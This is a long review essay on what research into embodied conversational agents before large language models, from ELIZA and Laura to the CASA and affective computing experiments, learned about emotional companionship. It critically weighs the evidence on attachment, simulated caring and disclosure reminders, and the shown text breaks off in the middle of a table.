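# What research on embodied conversational agents before large language models learned about emotional companionship

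## What the early agents were and how they worked

An embodied conversational agent is an animated or robotic character that talks with a person and uses a face, gaze, gesture or posture as people do. Researchers began building these characters in the 1990s, mostly to make computers easier to use. A smaller group wanted to know whether a person could form something like a relationship with one, and over the next two decades they built exercise coaches, interviewers, robot pets and talking companions for older people. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, have since made fluent conversation with a machine ordinary. Many people now use products built on LLMs as friends, partners or confidants, whether or not the products are sold for that purpose. These companions do much of what the early builders wanted, but they work very differently,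 which affects which of the earlier findings still apply.

### From ELIZA to virtual humans

Histories of these agents usually start with ELIZA, a program with no body that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote between 1964 and 1966. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared mainframe, and the program typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method in detail because he hoped an explanation would make the program seem less magical. The program scanned the sentence from left to right for words in a keyword dictionary. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into pieces, and each template had rules for reassembling some of them. For example, one template matches "you", then any words, then "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", its rule drops the opening, keeps "hate", and produces "What makes you think I hate you". The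 program could do this without knowing what "hate" means. If a sentence contained several keywords, the program chose between them by rank. If it contained none, the program typed a content-free remark or brought back an earlier transformation.

The keywords and rules formed a script, separate from the program. The famous script produced roughly the replies of a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's words back to the patient. Weizenbaum picked the role because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has a reason for asking, and this assumption makes the reply seem intelligent. The title of an IEEE Spectrum article, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, describes how some users reacted.

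According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted ELIZA to be a platform for research into human-machine conversation and did not intend to invent the chatbot. Nor did he plan it as a companion. ELIZA became a chatbot through other people's copies. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) traces how a version in the programming language Lisp spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and how a magazine printed a version in BASIC in 1977, just as home computers went on sale. Weizenbaum's own code remained unseen in his papers until 2021.

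Emotion became an engineering topic in the 1990s, though not a respectable one at first. Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the MIT Media Lab, had been working on computer vision. Her filters could detect lines and edges, but not what mattered to the person looking. Reading neuroscience convinced her that emotion helps people judge what matters. Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalls defining the new field in 1995 as "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". A journal rejected her manifesto, and one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. In practice, affective computing came to mean research on machines that recognise, express or respond to human emotion. Picard, in *Affective Computing for HCI*, later listed four aims for the lab's work, the first of which was to reduce users' frustration, but did not include building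 a companion.

At the same lab, around 2000, Justine Cassell and her colleagues built REA, a life-sized animated estate agent on a projection screen. Two cameras tracked the visitor's head and hands, and a microphone picked up speech. *Relational Agents* (Bickmore, 2003), a doctoral thesis that Picard and Cassell supervised, describes the software. It treated every contribution to the conversation as both conveying something about houses and keeping the conversation orderly, for instance by starting or ending a turn to speak. REA's reflexes, such as following the visitor with her eyes, bypassed the slower planning and took less than 200 milliseconds.

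Timothy Bickmore added a planner for small talk. It kept three scores for the relationship with the client: how deep their acquaintance was, how broad it was, and how like-minded the two seemed. Each topic also had a threat level, low for the weather and high for money. If the scores were too low for the next business question, the planner chose something harmless to say first. In one run that Bickmore prints, REA complains about Boston winters, asks about bedrooms and the subway, then gossips about the Media Lab before asking what the client can afford. By that point the depth score has risen from 0 to 0.7.

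Each visitor talked to REA only once. Bickmore and Picard coined the term "relational agent" for a computer artefact designed instead to build and keep a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. Relational behaviour is anything an agent says or does to build closeness rather than to get the task done, such as small talk, empathy and recalling earlier conversations. Their first relational agent was Laura, an animated exercise adviser in a system named FitTrack, which they tested in a month-long study with 101 participants.

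European consortia took up the idea of a long-term companion later in the decade. COMPANIONS worked on talking partners, some for older people, and LIREC on robots and on-screen characters meant to share people's surroundings for long periods. Meanwhile, the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California was building virtual humans, which are embodied conversational agents that look human, first for military training and then for health care. The best known is the interviewer in its SimSensei system, which used cameras and a microphone to look for signs of distress while a person talked. Such a character is hard to get right because many parts have to work together, and an accurate sentence can still feel socially wrong if the voice or timing is off. Daeglau, Getzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Communication*, list speech recognition, language generation,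 speech synthesis, animation, facial expression, gaze and body movement among these parts.

### One turn with Laura

FitTrack ran on participants' home computers. A lightweight program on the PC drew Laura and spoke her lines in a synthetic voice, while a server held the dialogue and the records. The dialogue was a network of states. Each state generally specified a line for the agent, a menu of replies for the user, and what to do after each reply (Bickmore, Caruso and colleagues, *It's just like you talk to a friend*).

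Bickmore's thesis prints one of these states, GC_16, in full. The scriptwriter has to write only Laura's line, "Are you going to work out tomorrow?", and two replies, each with the state it leads to. "I can't." leads to GC_19 and "Yep." leads to GC_18.

Before anyone logged in, a compiler checked the script for loops and dead ends. It also passed Laura's lines through BEAT, a program that chose nonverbal behaviour to suit the text. The resulting instructions could place a movement on a particular word, such as a short beat of the left hand on "walking". The script's author guided some of these choices by labelling the talk as task, social, empathetic or encouraging. BEAT turned the label into changes of facial expression, apparent distance from the viewer and tone of voice. Laura had about 250 short animation clips and four faces, three of which were used in the trial.

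When a participant reaches GC_16, the server sends the finished instructions to the PC, and Laura asks her question. The server waits for the PC to report that she has finished, then adds a third choice, "Could you repeat that?", to the menu and sends it. When the participant clicks "Yep.", the PC tells the server only that item two was chosen. The server moves to GC_18 and repeats the cycle. If the participant does nothing, Laura repeats herself after 30 seconds, later asks "Are you there?", and eventually walks off the screen.

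The system stored facts about each user in a database. It had 86 named properties, including the user's exercise companion, current obstacle to exercising, favourite cuisine and plans for the weekend. Some were stored with the number of the conversation in which they came up, so the software could check whether a user had felt ill for several sessions running. Any state could read these entries or write new ones. A line could also contain a gap that the server filled with a stored word just before Laura spoke, which produced questions like "Did you play tennis again today?" For variety, authors could write several versions of a line and let the server pick one at random.

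The design was simple, but thirty daily conversations required 76 networks with 974 states in total. There were separate networks for users who were angry, frustrated, disappointed, injured or tired, and others for users who were still tired the next day. Several conversations shared scripts, such as the one for responding to a new illness. The main dialogue switched to a shared script when needed and then resumed.

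The growth of the relationship was scripted too. REA had kept scores for closeness, but FitTrack only counted sessions. Laura used more small talk, humour and talk about the relationship over the first seven conversations, because psychotherapy research suggested that the bond between helper and client has usually formed by then. Participants who found Laura irritating therefore got much the same progression from stranger to friend as those who liked her, although they could cut the small talk short by saying they were in a hurry.

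### Why the builders chose menus

Later agents used menus instead of a microphone like REA's, partly because speech recognition around 2000 made too many mistakes with casual talk. Bickmore also worried that a text box or microphone would invite people to say anything, and that a system able to handle only a little of it would disappoint them repeatedly.

The REA experiment had shown that better recognition would not have been enough. It was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a system that participants may be told is automatic. Fifty-eight people talked to REA about renting an apartment, either in front of the screen or by telephone. A "wizard" behind the screen listened, typed in the city, number of bedrooms and price each person wanted, and triggered REA's lines from a script. Participants first watched a one-minute video with advice about her speech recognition software,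 partly to maintain the deception.

The method lets researchers study reactions to a machine that nobody can build yet. But the results describe a machine that understands speech as well as a person does, so researchers learn little about how people would have put up with the real one. In this study, the conversation suffered even though the wizard understood everything, because the wizard could answer only with prepared lines. Participants who took the initiative often found REA talking over them. Bickmore and Picard report in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* that people came away feeling she wasn't really listening.

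A menu deals with both problems because users can say only things that already have a written answer. Most of the people Bickmore and Picard surveyed found the menus natural and fluid, both for social conversation and for conversations about health. Bickmore and colleagues suggested that in the later version for older adults, people whose speech had become impaired might find it easier to pick a sentence than to produce one.

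But menus also put words in people's mouths. In one transcript a participant greets the agent with "Hi Laura, great to see you." It reads like affection. FitTrack's greeting network allowed four inputs in all, though, and the researchers had written them. Warm transcripts from this period show what a person was willing to click on, which is some evidence of feeling but a good deal weaker than the same words typed unprompted. (Some states did open a text box, so a few of the users' lines are their own.)

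### Scripted agents and LLM companions

According to Daeglau and colleagues, earlier agents matched patterns, whereas large language models take context into account and generate an individual response. For companionship, several other differences matter at least as much as this technical one.

| | Laura in FitTrack | A typical LLM companion |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A short menu, occasionally a text box | Anything the person types or says |
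| Replies | Lines that researchers wrote in advance, with gaps to fill | New text for every turn, which nobody has checked beforehand |
| Memory | 86 properties that the designers chose | The current conversation, often with notes from earlier ones |
| Availability | One conversation a day for a month | Any hour, for as long as the service runs |
| Operator | A university laboratory running a study | Usually a company that needs revenue from its users |
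| Scale | 101 people, including a control group that never met Laura | Up to many millions |

People can reveal more to an agent that accepts open input. Laura's designers had foreseen that a user might be upset about another person, and they included a property for that person's name. The system mostly had no place for anything they had not foreseen. An LLM companion does not have this limit, and whatever the user confides in it goes to a company.

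Prepared replies made it easier to test the effect of relational behaviour. The scripting language let researchers write one line for the relational version of Laura and another for a non-relational version, while keeping the exercise programme the same. When the two groups of users differed, the relational behaviour was the obvious explanation. This effect is harder to isolate with a language model, because an instruction to be warmer may also change the advice, the length of the answers and which of the user's statements the model leaves unchallenged.

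Who controls the system also matters. FitTrack allowed one conversation a day, had a set end date, and flagged emotionally distraught participants in its database so that the operator could act. A company may well build in its own safeguards, but it also has a reason to want more engagement (how much a person chooses to use a system over time), and more engagement does not necessarily do the person any good.

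The absence of disasters in the early studies is weak evidence that companions are safe, because small trials are unlikely to reveal rare harms. If a companion seriously harmed one user in ten thousand, a trial with a hundred people would almost certainly include no cases, but a product with ten million users would harm a thousand.

The body may matter less than the name "embodied conversational agent" suggests. Many of the machines in the older research used only text or a voice, as many LLM companions do. Bickmore and Picard note that most experiments on social responses to computers had used text-only interfaces.

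### What kind of evidence the period left

Most of it comes from single sessions. When Bickmore and Picard began the FitTrack trial, every study they knew of on relational agents, and on conversational agents generally, had brought people in once. Such experiments can be good at isolating a cause, since the researcher can assign people at random and vary one behaviour. They cannot show whether an effect survives the second week. Bickmore and Picard's cautionary example is Clippit, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office. It must have done well in short tests, they reasoned, or Microsoft would not have released it, and many users came to hate it. (That it tested well is their inference, not something they had data on.)

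A few trials lasted weeks or months. FitTrack's participants, largely MIT students and staff, were supposed to use the system daily for 30 days. The version for older adults ran in Boston homes for two months in 2003, with ten people assigned to the agent and eleven to a control group. Trials like these are much closer to how people use companion apps, but they are small. A trial with 21 people is likely to detect only a large difference between the groups.

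At the end of the Boston trial, an experimenter held a recorded interview of 15 to 30 minutes with each person who had been given the agent, then dismantled the computer and took it away. These interviews captured things that the questionnaires' rating scales missed. But the participants were talking to a representative of the project, so they may have spoken more kindly about Laura than they would have to a neighbour.

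Studies of online forums show what people tell one another about an agent when they aren't taking part in an experiment. Bickmore and Picard cite an analysis by Friedman and colleagues of posts on a discussion board about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. People who post about a robot dog are likely to be keener on it than other owners, so a forum can show that strong attachment happens but not how common it is.

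## Why people treat a known machine as a social partner

Laura's users knew she was a cartoon, and many grew fond of her anyway. A relational agent can only work if people can grow fond of a character they know is artificial. Weizenbaum had seen a similar reaction in the 1960s and did not welcome it.

### ELIZA's users

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum argued that people who feel understood protect that impression by crediting the other party with knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. The conversation he printed as typical shows how this can happen. The user says ELIZA is like the user's father in some ways, and ELIZA's rules produce a question about the resemblance. The user replies that ELIZA isn't very aggressive but doesn't want anyone to notice. Two exchanges later the user says, "You are afraid of me." ELIZA only turned the user's sentences into questions, and each question gave the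 user another chance to invent a personality for it.

A press essay reposted on The Mail Archive quotes Weizenbaum's remark that a few users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. His secretary, however, presumably knew it was a program, since she worked in his office. In a follow-up article, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reported that she had asked for some time with ELIZA and, after a few moments, asked him to leave the room. He took the story as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding.

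Ten years later, Weizenbaum was alarmed by how people had reacted to ELIZA. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, the University of St Andrews' lecture notes on his 1976 book, lists three reactions that had shocked him: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and others believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. Times Higher Education's *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur* quotes him as saying that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He decided that computers should not give responses that appear human.

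"Delusional" seems too strong a word for the secretary, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary is listening. Weizenbaum's evidence was a handful of anecdotes, and he didn't count the users who typed a few lines and got bored. The anecdotes still left him with the puzzle of how someone can know that something is a machine and behave as if it were a person.

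### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass at Stanford University ran experiments on this puzzle. They chose findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether each finding still held. This work became known as "computers are social actors", or CASA.

The founding experiment of CASA theory, from 1994, was about politeness. A student will probably rate a lesson more kindly if the tutor asks how good it was than if a third person asks. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes how Nass and his colleagues tested this with a computer as the tutor. The computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew. It then gave a twelve-question test, reported that the student had got eight answers right,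 and praised its own teaching. Everyone saw the same facts and got the same score, and the questions had no objectively correct answers. Ten students then rated the session on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in the next room, and ten with pencil and paper.

The students who stayed at the tutoring computer gave it an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who had moved next door. Their answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Little in the program's design could explain this politeness. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer", and never used language that suggested feelings. The students used computers every day, and many could program.

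In a flattery experiment by B. J. Fogg and Nass that comes closer to companionship, a computer praised people for their work on a task. The experimenters told some participants that the praise was sincere and others that it was unrelated to their performance. Both groups felt better about the computer and their own work than people who received neutral comments, and knowing that the praise was empty made little difference. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* summarises other experiments in the series, which found that people liked a computer better if it praised another computer than if it praised itself, and cooperated more with one on their own colour-coded team. People also applied gender stereotypes to machines, according to *Talking body*, a study of how an agent's body and voice affect how people perceive it.

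### Habit, pretence or manners towards the programmer

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the effects appeared even in people who explicitly denied that computers deserved this treatment. Nass and Youngme Moon therefore explained the effects as mindless, meaning that people act without deliberating. Over a lifetime, people learn scripts for social situations, such as being gracious about a compliment. A cue that normally comes from a person, such as praise, triggers the script before they consider whether it applies. They know that the machine has no feelings to hurt, but they don't use that knowledge when they fill in the form.

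Reeves and Nass also offered an evolutionary account. They argued that human brains developed when only living things showed rich social behaviour, so people accept what seems real as real, and doubting it takes effort. If the reaction evolved, it should persist however much experience people have with computers, whereas the habit account allows a new habit to replace it. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a later revision of the theory, in which people who spend a lot of time with talking machines gradually learn separate scripts for dealing with them.

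One of at least two other possible explanations for the results is that people were being polite to whoever wrote the program. The politeness experiment makes this unlikely, because the tutoring program had the same author wherever students filled in the questionnaire, so those who did it next door had just as much reason to spare the programmer's feelings. The idea is harder to dismiss for online services. According to the encyclopedia article *Computers are social actors*, Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that people using cloud computing judged the system by thinking about the company providing it rather than the machine in front of them. Users of an LLM companion may well feel both affection for the character and irritation with its maker.

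Or people may knowingly play along, as they do with a puppet or a novel. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, an LLM companion the researchers had built. One participant said it had "a mind of its own". The researchers think people can know an AI is engineered and still engage with it as a human-like companion, and they want designs that make this suspension of disbelief safe. This explanation fits companions better than it fits the 1994 experiment, in which students rated tutoring software and nobody had invited them to pretend.

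The same person can do all of these things at different moments, but the balance between them matters for risk. Someone who is playing can stop, at least in principle, while someone responding out of habit may keep doing so even when they would rather not.

### The replications

Nobody had directly repeated the politeness experiment for almost thirty years until Heyselaar did so with 132 participants in the Netherlands, following the original scripts on a modern desktop computer. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The original difference works out to about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment, and the new study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference a third of that size. The variation in the answers didn't show the white-lie pattern either.

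Heyselaar argues that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. A computer that commented on its user's performance was a novelty in the early 1990s but is ordinary today. This would contradict Reeves and Nass, who held that everyone responds this way regardless of experience. Heyselaar supports the argument by sorting earlier studies: the effect appeared with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. This sorting looks rather convenient, since few people in 2003 could have been used to chatbots.

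Luck may also explain much of the original result. Small studies that report an effect tend to exaggerate it, because they can detect only large effects.

Heyselaar raises a third possibility, that people now assume all computers are connected. If participants thought the tutoring computer had access to what they typed in the next room, they may have been polite in both rooms. The averages are compatible with this, since both groups in the replication scored close to the polite group of 1994 and well above the franker one. This is only a hint, because comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is a weak test. Politeness is also only one of the effects in the original series. The flattery result, which matters more for companions, still needs a direct replication of this kind.

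Research with robots also casts doubt on the strong version of the theory. *One size fits all?* adapted a task that measures small acts of consideration between people, and found that participants treated robots less considerately than people treat humans. So the claim that people treat computers like people is too sweeping. People respond socially to some machines, in some respects, and often more weakly than to other people.

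Whether this extends to LLMs is partly a guess. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's result but expects the effect to hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give much richer social cues than a 1990s desktop. Only the first reason will weaken as chatbots become ordinary.

Some more direct evidence suggests that people's responses to an LLM can differ from what they say about it. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) measured attachment before and after a period of use. Of 45 people whose attachment scores rose, 21 disagreed that they had become emotionally attached. They mentioned the text-only interface and the AI's limited emotional intelligence. This resembles the denials in the CASA experiments, although the 21 may have been right, because familiarity alone can also raise a score. Overall,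 the two measures were correlated (0.50).

### The argument over simulated caring

If people respond to social cues from a machine they know is a machine, designers can use those cues deliberately. Critics call this deception. *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, refers to "deceptive anthropomorphism" and to companies rushing to make "counterfeit humans". Picard, her colleague Jonathan Klein and Bickmore had faced the same charge over much simpler systems. Their basic reply was that users know the system is a machine and that it helps them.

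Bickmore and colleagues gave the fullest version after their trial with older adults in Boston. They divided the objection into two claims: that users think they are dealing with a person, and that the deception is unnecessary because an ordinary interface would work as well. Against the first, they pointed out that the experimenters had introduced Laura as a "cartoon character" and that she regularly described herself as "just a computer character with limited capabilities". In one transcript the user asks where she is from, and she answers that she was created in Boston. (A later experiment gave an agent an invented human life story, which is harder to defend on these grounds.)

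Against the second claim, they argued that coaching depends on empathy and a good relationship, neither of which is possible without language. When a system uses language, people infer its personality and its attitude towards them, even from a short text message, so a coaching program will inevitably seem somewhat human. They also thought an open text box could be the more deceptive design if the program behind it could respond in only a few ways.

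The interviews at the end of the two months mostly support their first reply. Eight of the ten people who had used Laura placed her somewhere between a computer and a person. "I realized it was not a human being but it was not a computer," one said. Another sometimes forgot that Laura wasn't human, then caught herself and laughed. Two compared the experience to talking to the television. Nobody seems to have believed for long that Laura was a real person.

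But a machine can admit to being a machine and still pretend to care, and the interviews support the critics on this point. Several participants felt that Laura liked them and cared about them. One inferred this from her voice: "she sound like she like me." Nothing in the software corresponded to liking anyone. Laura became friendlier as the number of sessions increased, regardless of who the user was. Another participant went away for a weekend and "began to feel bad about Laura, stuck in that box". Laura had reminded these participants that she was a machine, and they knew it, but they still held false beliefs about her feelings.

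Believing that an exercise coach was fond of them may not have harmed users, since the coach was meant only to get them walking. The argument that the pretence was necessary is weaker. Bickmore and colleagues note in its defence that Laura's users increased their walking more than the control group. However, the control group had pedometers and leaflets but no agent, so the trial can't show that the caring made the difference. The earlier trial at MIT did compare a caring Laura with a businesslike one, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups increased their exercise. For exercise, at least, the critics may be right that the pretence was unnecessary.

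### Does it help to remind people?

Laws in New York and California now require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human, in the hope that users will become less attached. In February 2026, researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that the evidence does not support this hope and that reminders can do harm. They made the argument in an opinion paper, which reports no trial. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, some parts of which are better supported than others.

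The best-supported part of this claim is that people know they are talking to a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbot labels in an experiment on persuasion, with about 500 people in each group. Afterwards, 98% of those who saw no label correctly said they had been talking to a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw a label. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing one. The participants were not companion app users, but people who seek out a companion app have, if anything, less reason to be confused.

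*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. The Laura user who had the guilty weekend probably felt something similar, though her feelings sound much milder.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or spread gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. On this view, a reminder that no human is listening is reassuring. But Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which people revealed more, and felt more supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. Both could be right if most people prefer a human listener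 but many of those who choose a companion app don't. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that a reminder would increase confiding in general.

The most serious objection to reminders is that telling lonely people their one source of support isn't human may make them feel lonelier. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told an AI companion, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as though there was no one else. A badly timed notice could worsen that sadness, but the participant already felt it, so leaving out the notice would not have solved the problem. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that, in extreme cases, reminders could feed suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to join the chatbot in its own reality. They mention a young person whose final message expressed such a wish. A single message can't show what a reminder would have done,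 but the risk is a reason to test the wording carefully. They do not want to abolish reminders, which they expect to be less risky in less emotional conversations.

Users may gain more from hearing something they don't already know. In one arm of the labelling experiment, a notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade participants reduced persuasion, even though only 79% of them remembered it afterwards. Yun and colleagues did something similar at the end of their month-long study by showing participants the goals that Day had been pursuing in each conversation. Some felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted. This kind of disclosure also has a drawback, but it at least changes how people see the exchange. An equivalent for a commercial companion might be a notice that its maker earns more when the user stays longer.

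None of these studies randomly assigned companion users to receive regular reminders or none, then compared how attached they became. The Boston trial cannot answer this question either, because everyone who met Laura got her reminders. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that she and Laestadius are calling for research on it, including which wording works best.

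## Reading and showing emotion

Many of the cues that lead people to treat a machine as a social partner are signs of feeling, such as a worried face, a gentle voice or an apology. Researchers in affective computing wanted these signs to fit what the user felt at that moment, so a system has to work out what the user is feeling, choose a response, and express it through words, voice, face or movement. The user's reaction then gives the system something new to read, which is why researchers call the process an affective loop.

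A system can fail at any of these steps. It might mistake concentration for anger, recognise sadness correctly but answer with a joke, or choose a kind sentence but deliver it in a flat voice. The user may not know which step failed, only that the agent doesn't seem to understand. Separating the steps matters more for judging the research, because the best-known experiments tended to test one step and bypass the others.

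### Sympathy for a frustrated player

Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, avoided having to sense emotion by asking people how they felt. Seventy people tested a web-based game in a laboratory, with a chance of winning $100. For half of them, the game's character sometimes froze, as if the connection were slow, while the clock kept running. After five minutes the game stopped and the computer asked for an evaluation.

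The questionnaire had three versions. One left out feelings. Another let people describe the problem and how they felt about it, but didn't respond. The sympathetic version asked mostly the same questions, then replied according to how frustrated people said they were. A typical reply began "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game." The computer then asked whether that was about right, offered choices for correcting it, added that the experience "must feel lousy", and apologised for its own part. All of this was plain text. The researchers used friendly language in all three versions so that friendliness alone would not explain a difference.

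Everyone then played again without delays. The game was deliberately boring, and after three minutes people could quit or carry on for up to 20 minutes. Those who had received sympathy played significantly longer than either other group. Letting people vent without a response had no detectable advantage over ignoring their feelings.

 

The researchers concluded that the computer had relieved people's frustration. But they inferred this from how long people kept playing a deliberately dull game, and sympathy also lengthened play among people whose game had never frozen. With only 11 or 12 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a larger effect on the frustrated players. Still, the results fit at least as well with the explanation that people are more willing to keep using a computer that responds warmly, whether or not they were upset. Some may also have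 felt they owed the computer some patience because it had apologised.

Klein's computer could respond accurately because people told it how they felt. Laura's empathy exchanges worked the same way, and many users of such menus complained that they couldn't explain themselves. Bickmore and Schulman (2007), in *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents*, tested whether an agent comforts people better if it lets them talk freely or restricts them to answers it can respond to properly. Sixteen people did timed mental arithmetic while the software kept adjusting the time limit to make them fail and played an irritating sound after each mistake. An animated agent named Louise then asked how they felt. In one version they picked from six answers, and she responded with suitable words and a suitable expression. In the other they could say whatever they liked, and she always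 replied, "Really? That is interesting to hear."

The restricted version did better on six of eight measures. Two of the differences counted as significant: people's positive mood fell less, and they were more satisfied with Louise, although satisfaction was low with both versions (3.2 against 2.6 on a seven-point scale). This evidence is weak because the study tested eight measures on only 15 usable participants. The satisfaction result is also borderline, since the published statistic gives a probability of about 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

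Bickmore and Schulman concluded that sophisticated emotion recognition can be counterproductive, but their experiment didn't use any. When people talked freely, Louise made no attempt to guess their feelings. The study mainly suggests that people dislike pouring out their feelings and getting a reply that would fit anything. An LLM companion can avoid this because it accepts free input and can respond to the details. It can still misread the user, and a fluent reply may make the mistake harder to notice. Klein's question about whether the computer had understood correctly would be a simple safeguard.

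Sympathy is emotion about the user, but an agent can also express emotion about itself. For example, a character playing cards might look pleased at its own luck or at the user's. *Computers that care* (Brave, Nass and Hutchinson, 2005) compared agents that showed empathic emotion, self-directed emotion, both or neither, with 96 participants. People found the empathic agents more likeable, trustworthy and caring, and felt more supported by them. Self-directed emotion had no such benefit. The study therefore gives little reason to expect people to like a companion more because it says it is lonely, although the effect could be different after months of daily conversation.

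### Nodding at the right moment

People also show without words that they are listening. The Rapport Agent, an animated listener from the Institute for Creative Technologies, never spoke. It nodded in response to changes in the pitch and loudness of the speaker's voice, and copied some of the speaker's head movements and posture shifts. It did this without processing what the speaker was saying.

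Earlier experiments had found that people talked longer and more fluently to the Rapport Agent than to a character making random, neutral movements. They couldn't show whether the timing of the nods mattered or whether people simply liked being nodded at. Gratch, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (2007) by replaying the nods the agent had produced for one speaker to a different speaker, so that the same movements came about as often but at the wrong moments.

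The participants retold scenes from a training video about sexual harassment. Twenty-four spoke to the responsive agent, 24 to the replayed one, 20 to a character that copied a real listener's head movements, and 20 to another person face to face. Everyone who saw a character believed that it showed a human listener's reactions. In the two agent conditions, the supposed listener was the researchers' accomplice. The experimenter gave the speaking part to whoever named the animal that came first in the alphabet, so the accomplice always said "zebra" to make sure the participant got it.

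On a rapport scale from 0 to 8, speakers gave the human listener an average of 5.5, the responsive agent 5.0, the badly timed agent 4.8 and the copied movements 4.5. Only the gap between the human and the copied movements was significant. Gratch and colleagues concluded that the responsive agent was as good as a human listener at creating rapport. But the badly timed agent's score didn't differ significantly from the human's either, and groups this small can't show that two listeners are equally good.

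The evidence that timing matters comes from how people spoke. The researchers matched 12 speakers who had received well-timed nods with 12 who had received the same nods replayed. Those who received the replayed, badly timed nods used fillers such as "um" 6.1 times a minute, compared with 3.8 for the others. But across all 48 speakers the rates were nearly the same, at 6.1 and 5.7, so the result may depend on which speakers happened to be paired.

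Later studies did not find much stronger effects from nodding. *The Effect of Design Features on Relationship Quality with Embodied Conversational Agents* (Loveys, Sebaratnam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 47 studies. Responsive nods and smiles had no significant effect on rapport in a study with 79 people, and copying users' facial expressions had no significant effect in a study with 108. In two other experiments, people disclosed more to characters that breathed, blinked, nodded and shifted posture, but they did not report more rapport. Gratch and colleagues had noticed in earlier work that nonverbal feedback often changes what people do without changing what they report. A questionnaire may therefore miss part of the effect.

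### Four characters with moods

SEMAINE, a European project, built agents that talked as well as listened. CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, describes the intended conversation as "shallow but emotion-rich". The idea came from chat shows. According to *Building Autonomous Sensitive Artificial Listeners* (Schröder, Bevacqua and colleagues, 2011), hosts seemed to notice a guest's emotion and reply with a noncommittal phrase that encouraged the guest to reveal more.

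Each of the project's four characters had a fixed mood and tried to draw the user into it. Poppy was cheerful, Spike angry, Obadiah gloomy and Prudence matter-of-fact. All their lines came from a script. Poppy might tell a gloomy user, "There must be good things that you remember!" Obadiah would agree with the same user, saying, "It wears you down, doesn't it?" When the software had no better line, it used phrases like "Really?"

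Before automating the characters, the team tested how much a listener needed to understand. A human operator chose the character's lines while the user talked. In some conversations, they filtered the sound so that the operator could hear the user's tone of voice but very few words, and the interaction hardly suffered. They then cut the sound, so the operator had only the user's face to go on, and users' ratings were only slightly worse.

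The automatic version had to read these signals itself, using a camera, a microphone and a few emotional keywords. On two test recordings, its estimates of how positive the user felt agreed only weakly with a human rater's, with a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Human raters didn't agree especially well with one another either, with a correlation of 0.51. A basic difficulty with emotion recognition is that there is often no undisputed right answer for the software to learn.

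Thirty people, mostly young women studying psychology, then talked to two versions of each of the four characters, for around three minutes at a time. One version had expressive voices and faces and reacted while the user spoke. The other had flat voices and blank faces and didn't react while the user spoke. Of the 29 people with a preference, 24 chose the expressive version. An observer judged users to be at least "quite engaged" for most of the conversation in 34% of the expressive conversations and 6% of the others. The observer couldn't see the character but could hear the conversation through an open door, so could probably tell which version was running.

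Expression clearly made the characters more engaging, at least for three minutes. The experiment can't show whether reading the user's emotions helped, because the comparison version lacked only the expressive output. It also can't separate the effects of voice, face and feedback.

Users consistently rated Obadiah highest of the automatic characters. He was designed to make people as gloomy as he was. Nobody measured whether he succeeded, and users may have rated him highly simply because a gloomy manner suited the synthetic voice. Still, the result is a reason for caution about engagement scores, since a companion that agrees with someone's despair could score well.

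### Whether the body mattered

If faces and gestures produced most of the benefit, we could learn little from the older findings about companions that exist only as text. Loveys and colleagues found several comparisons between agents with and without a visible body, and one between an animated agent and a robot.

| Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
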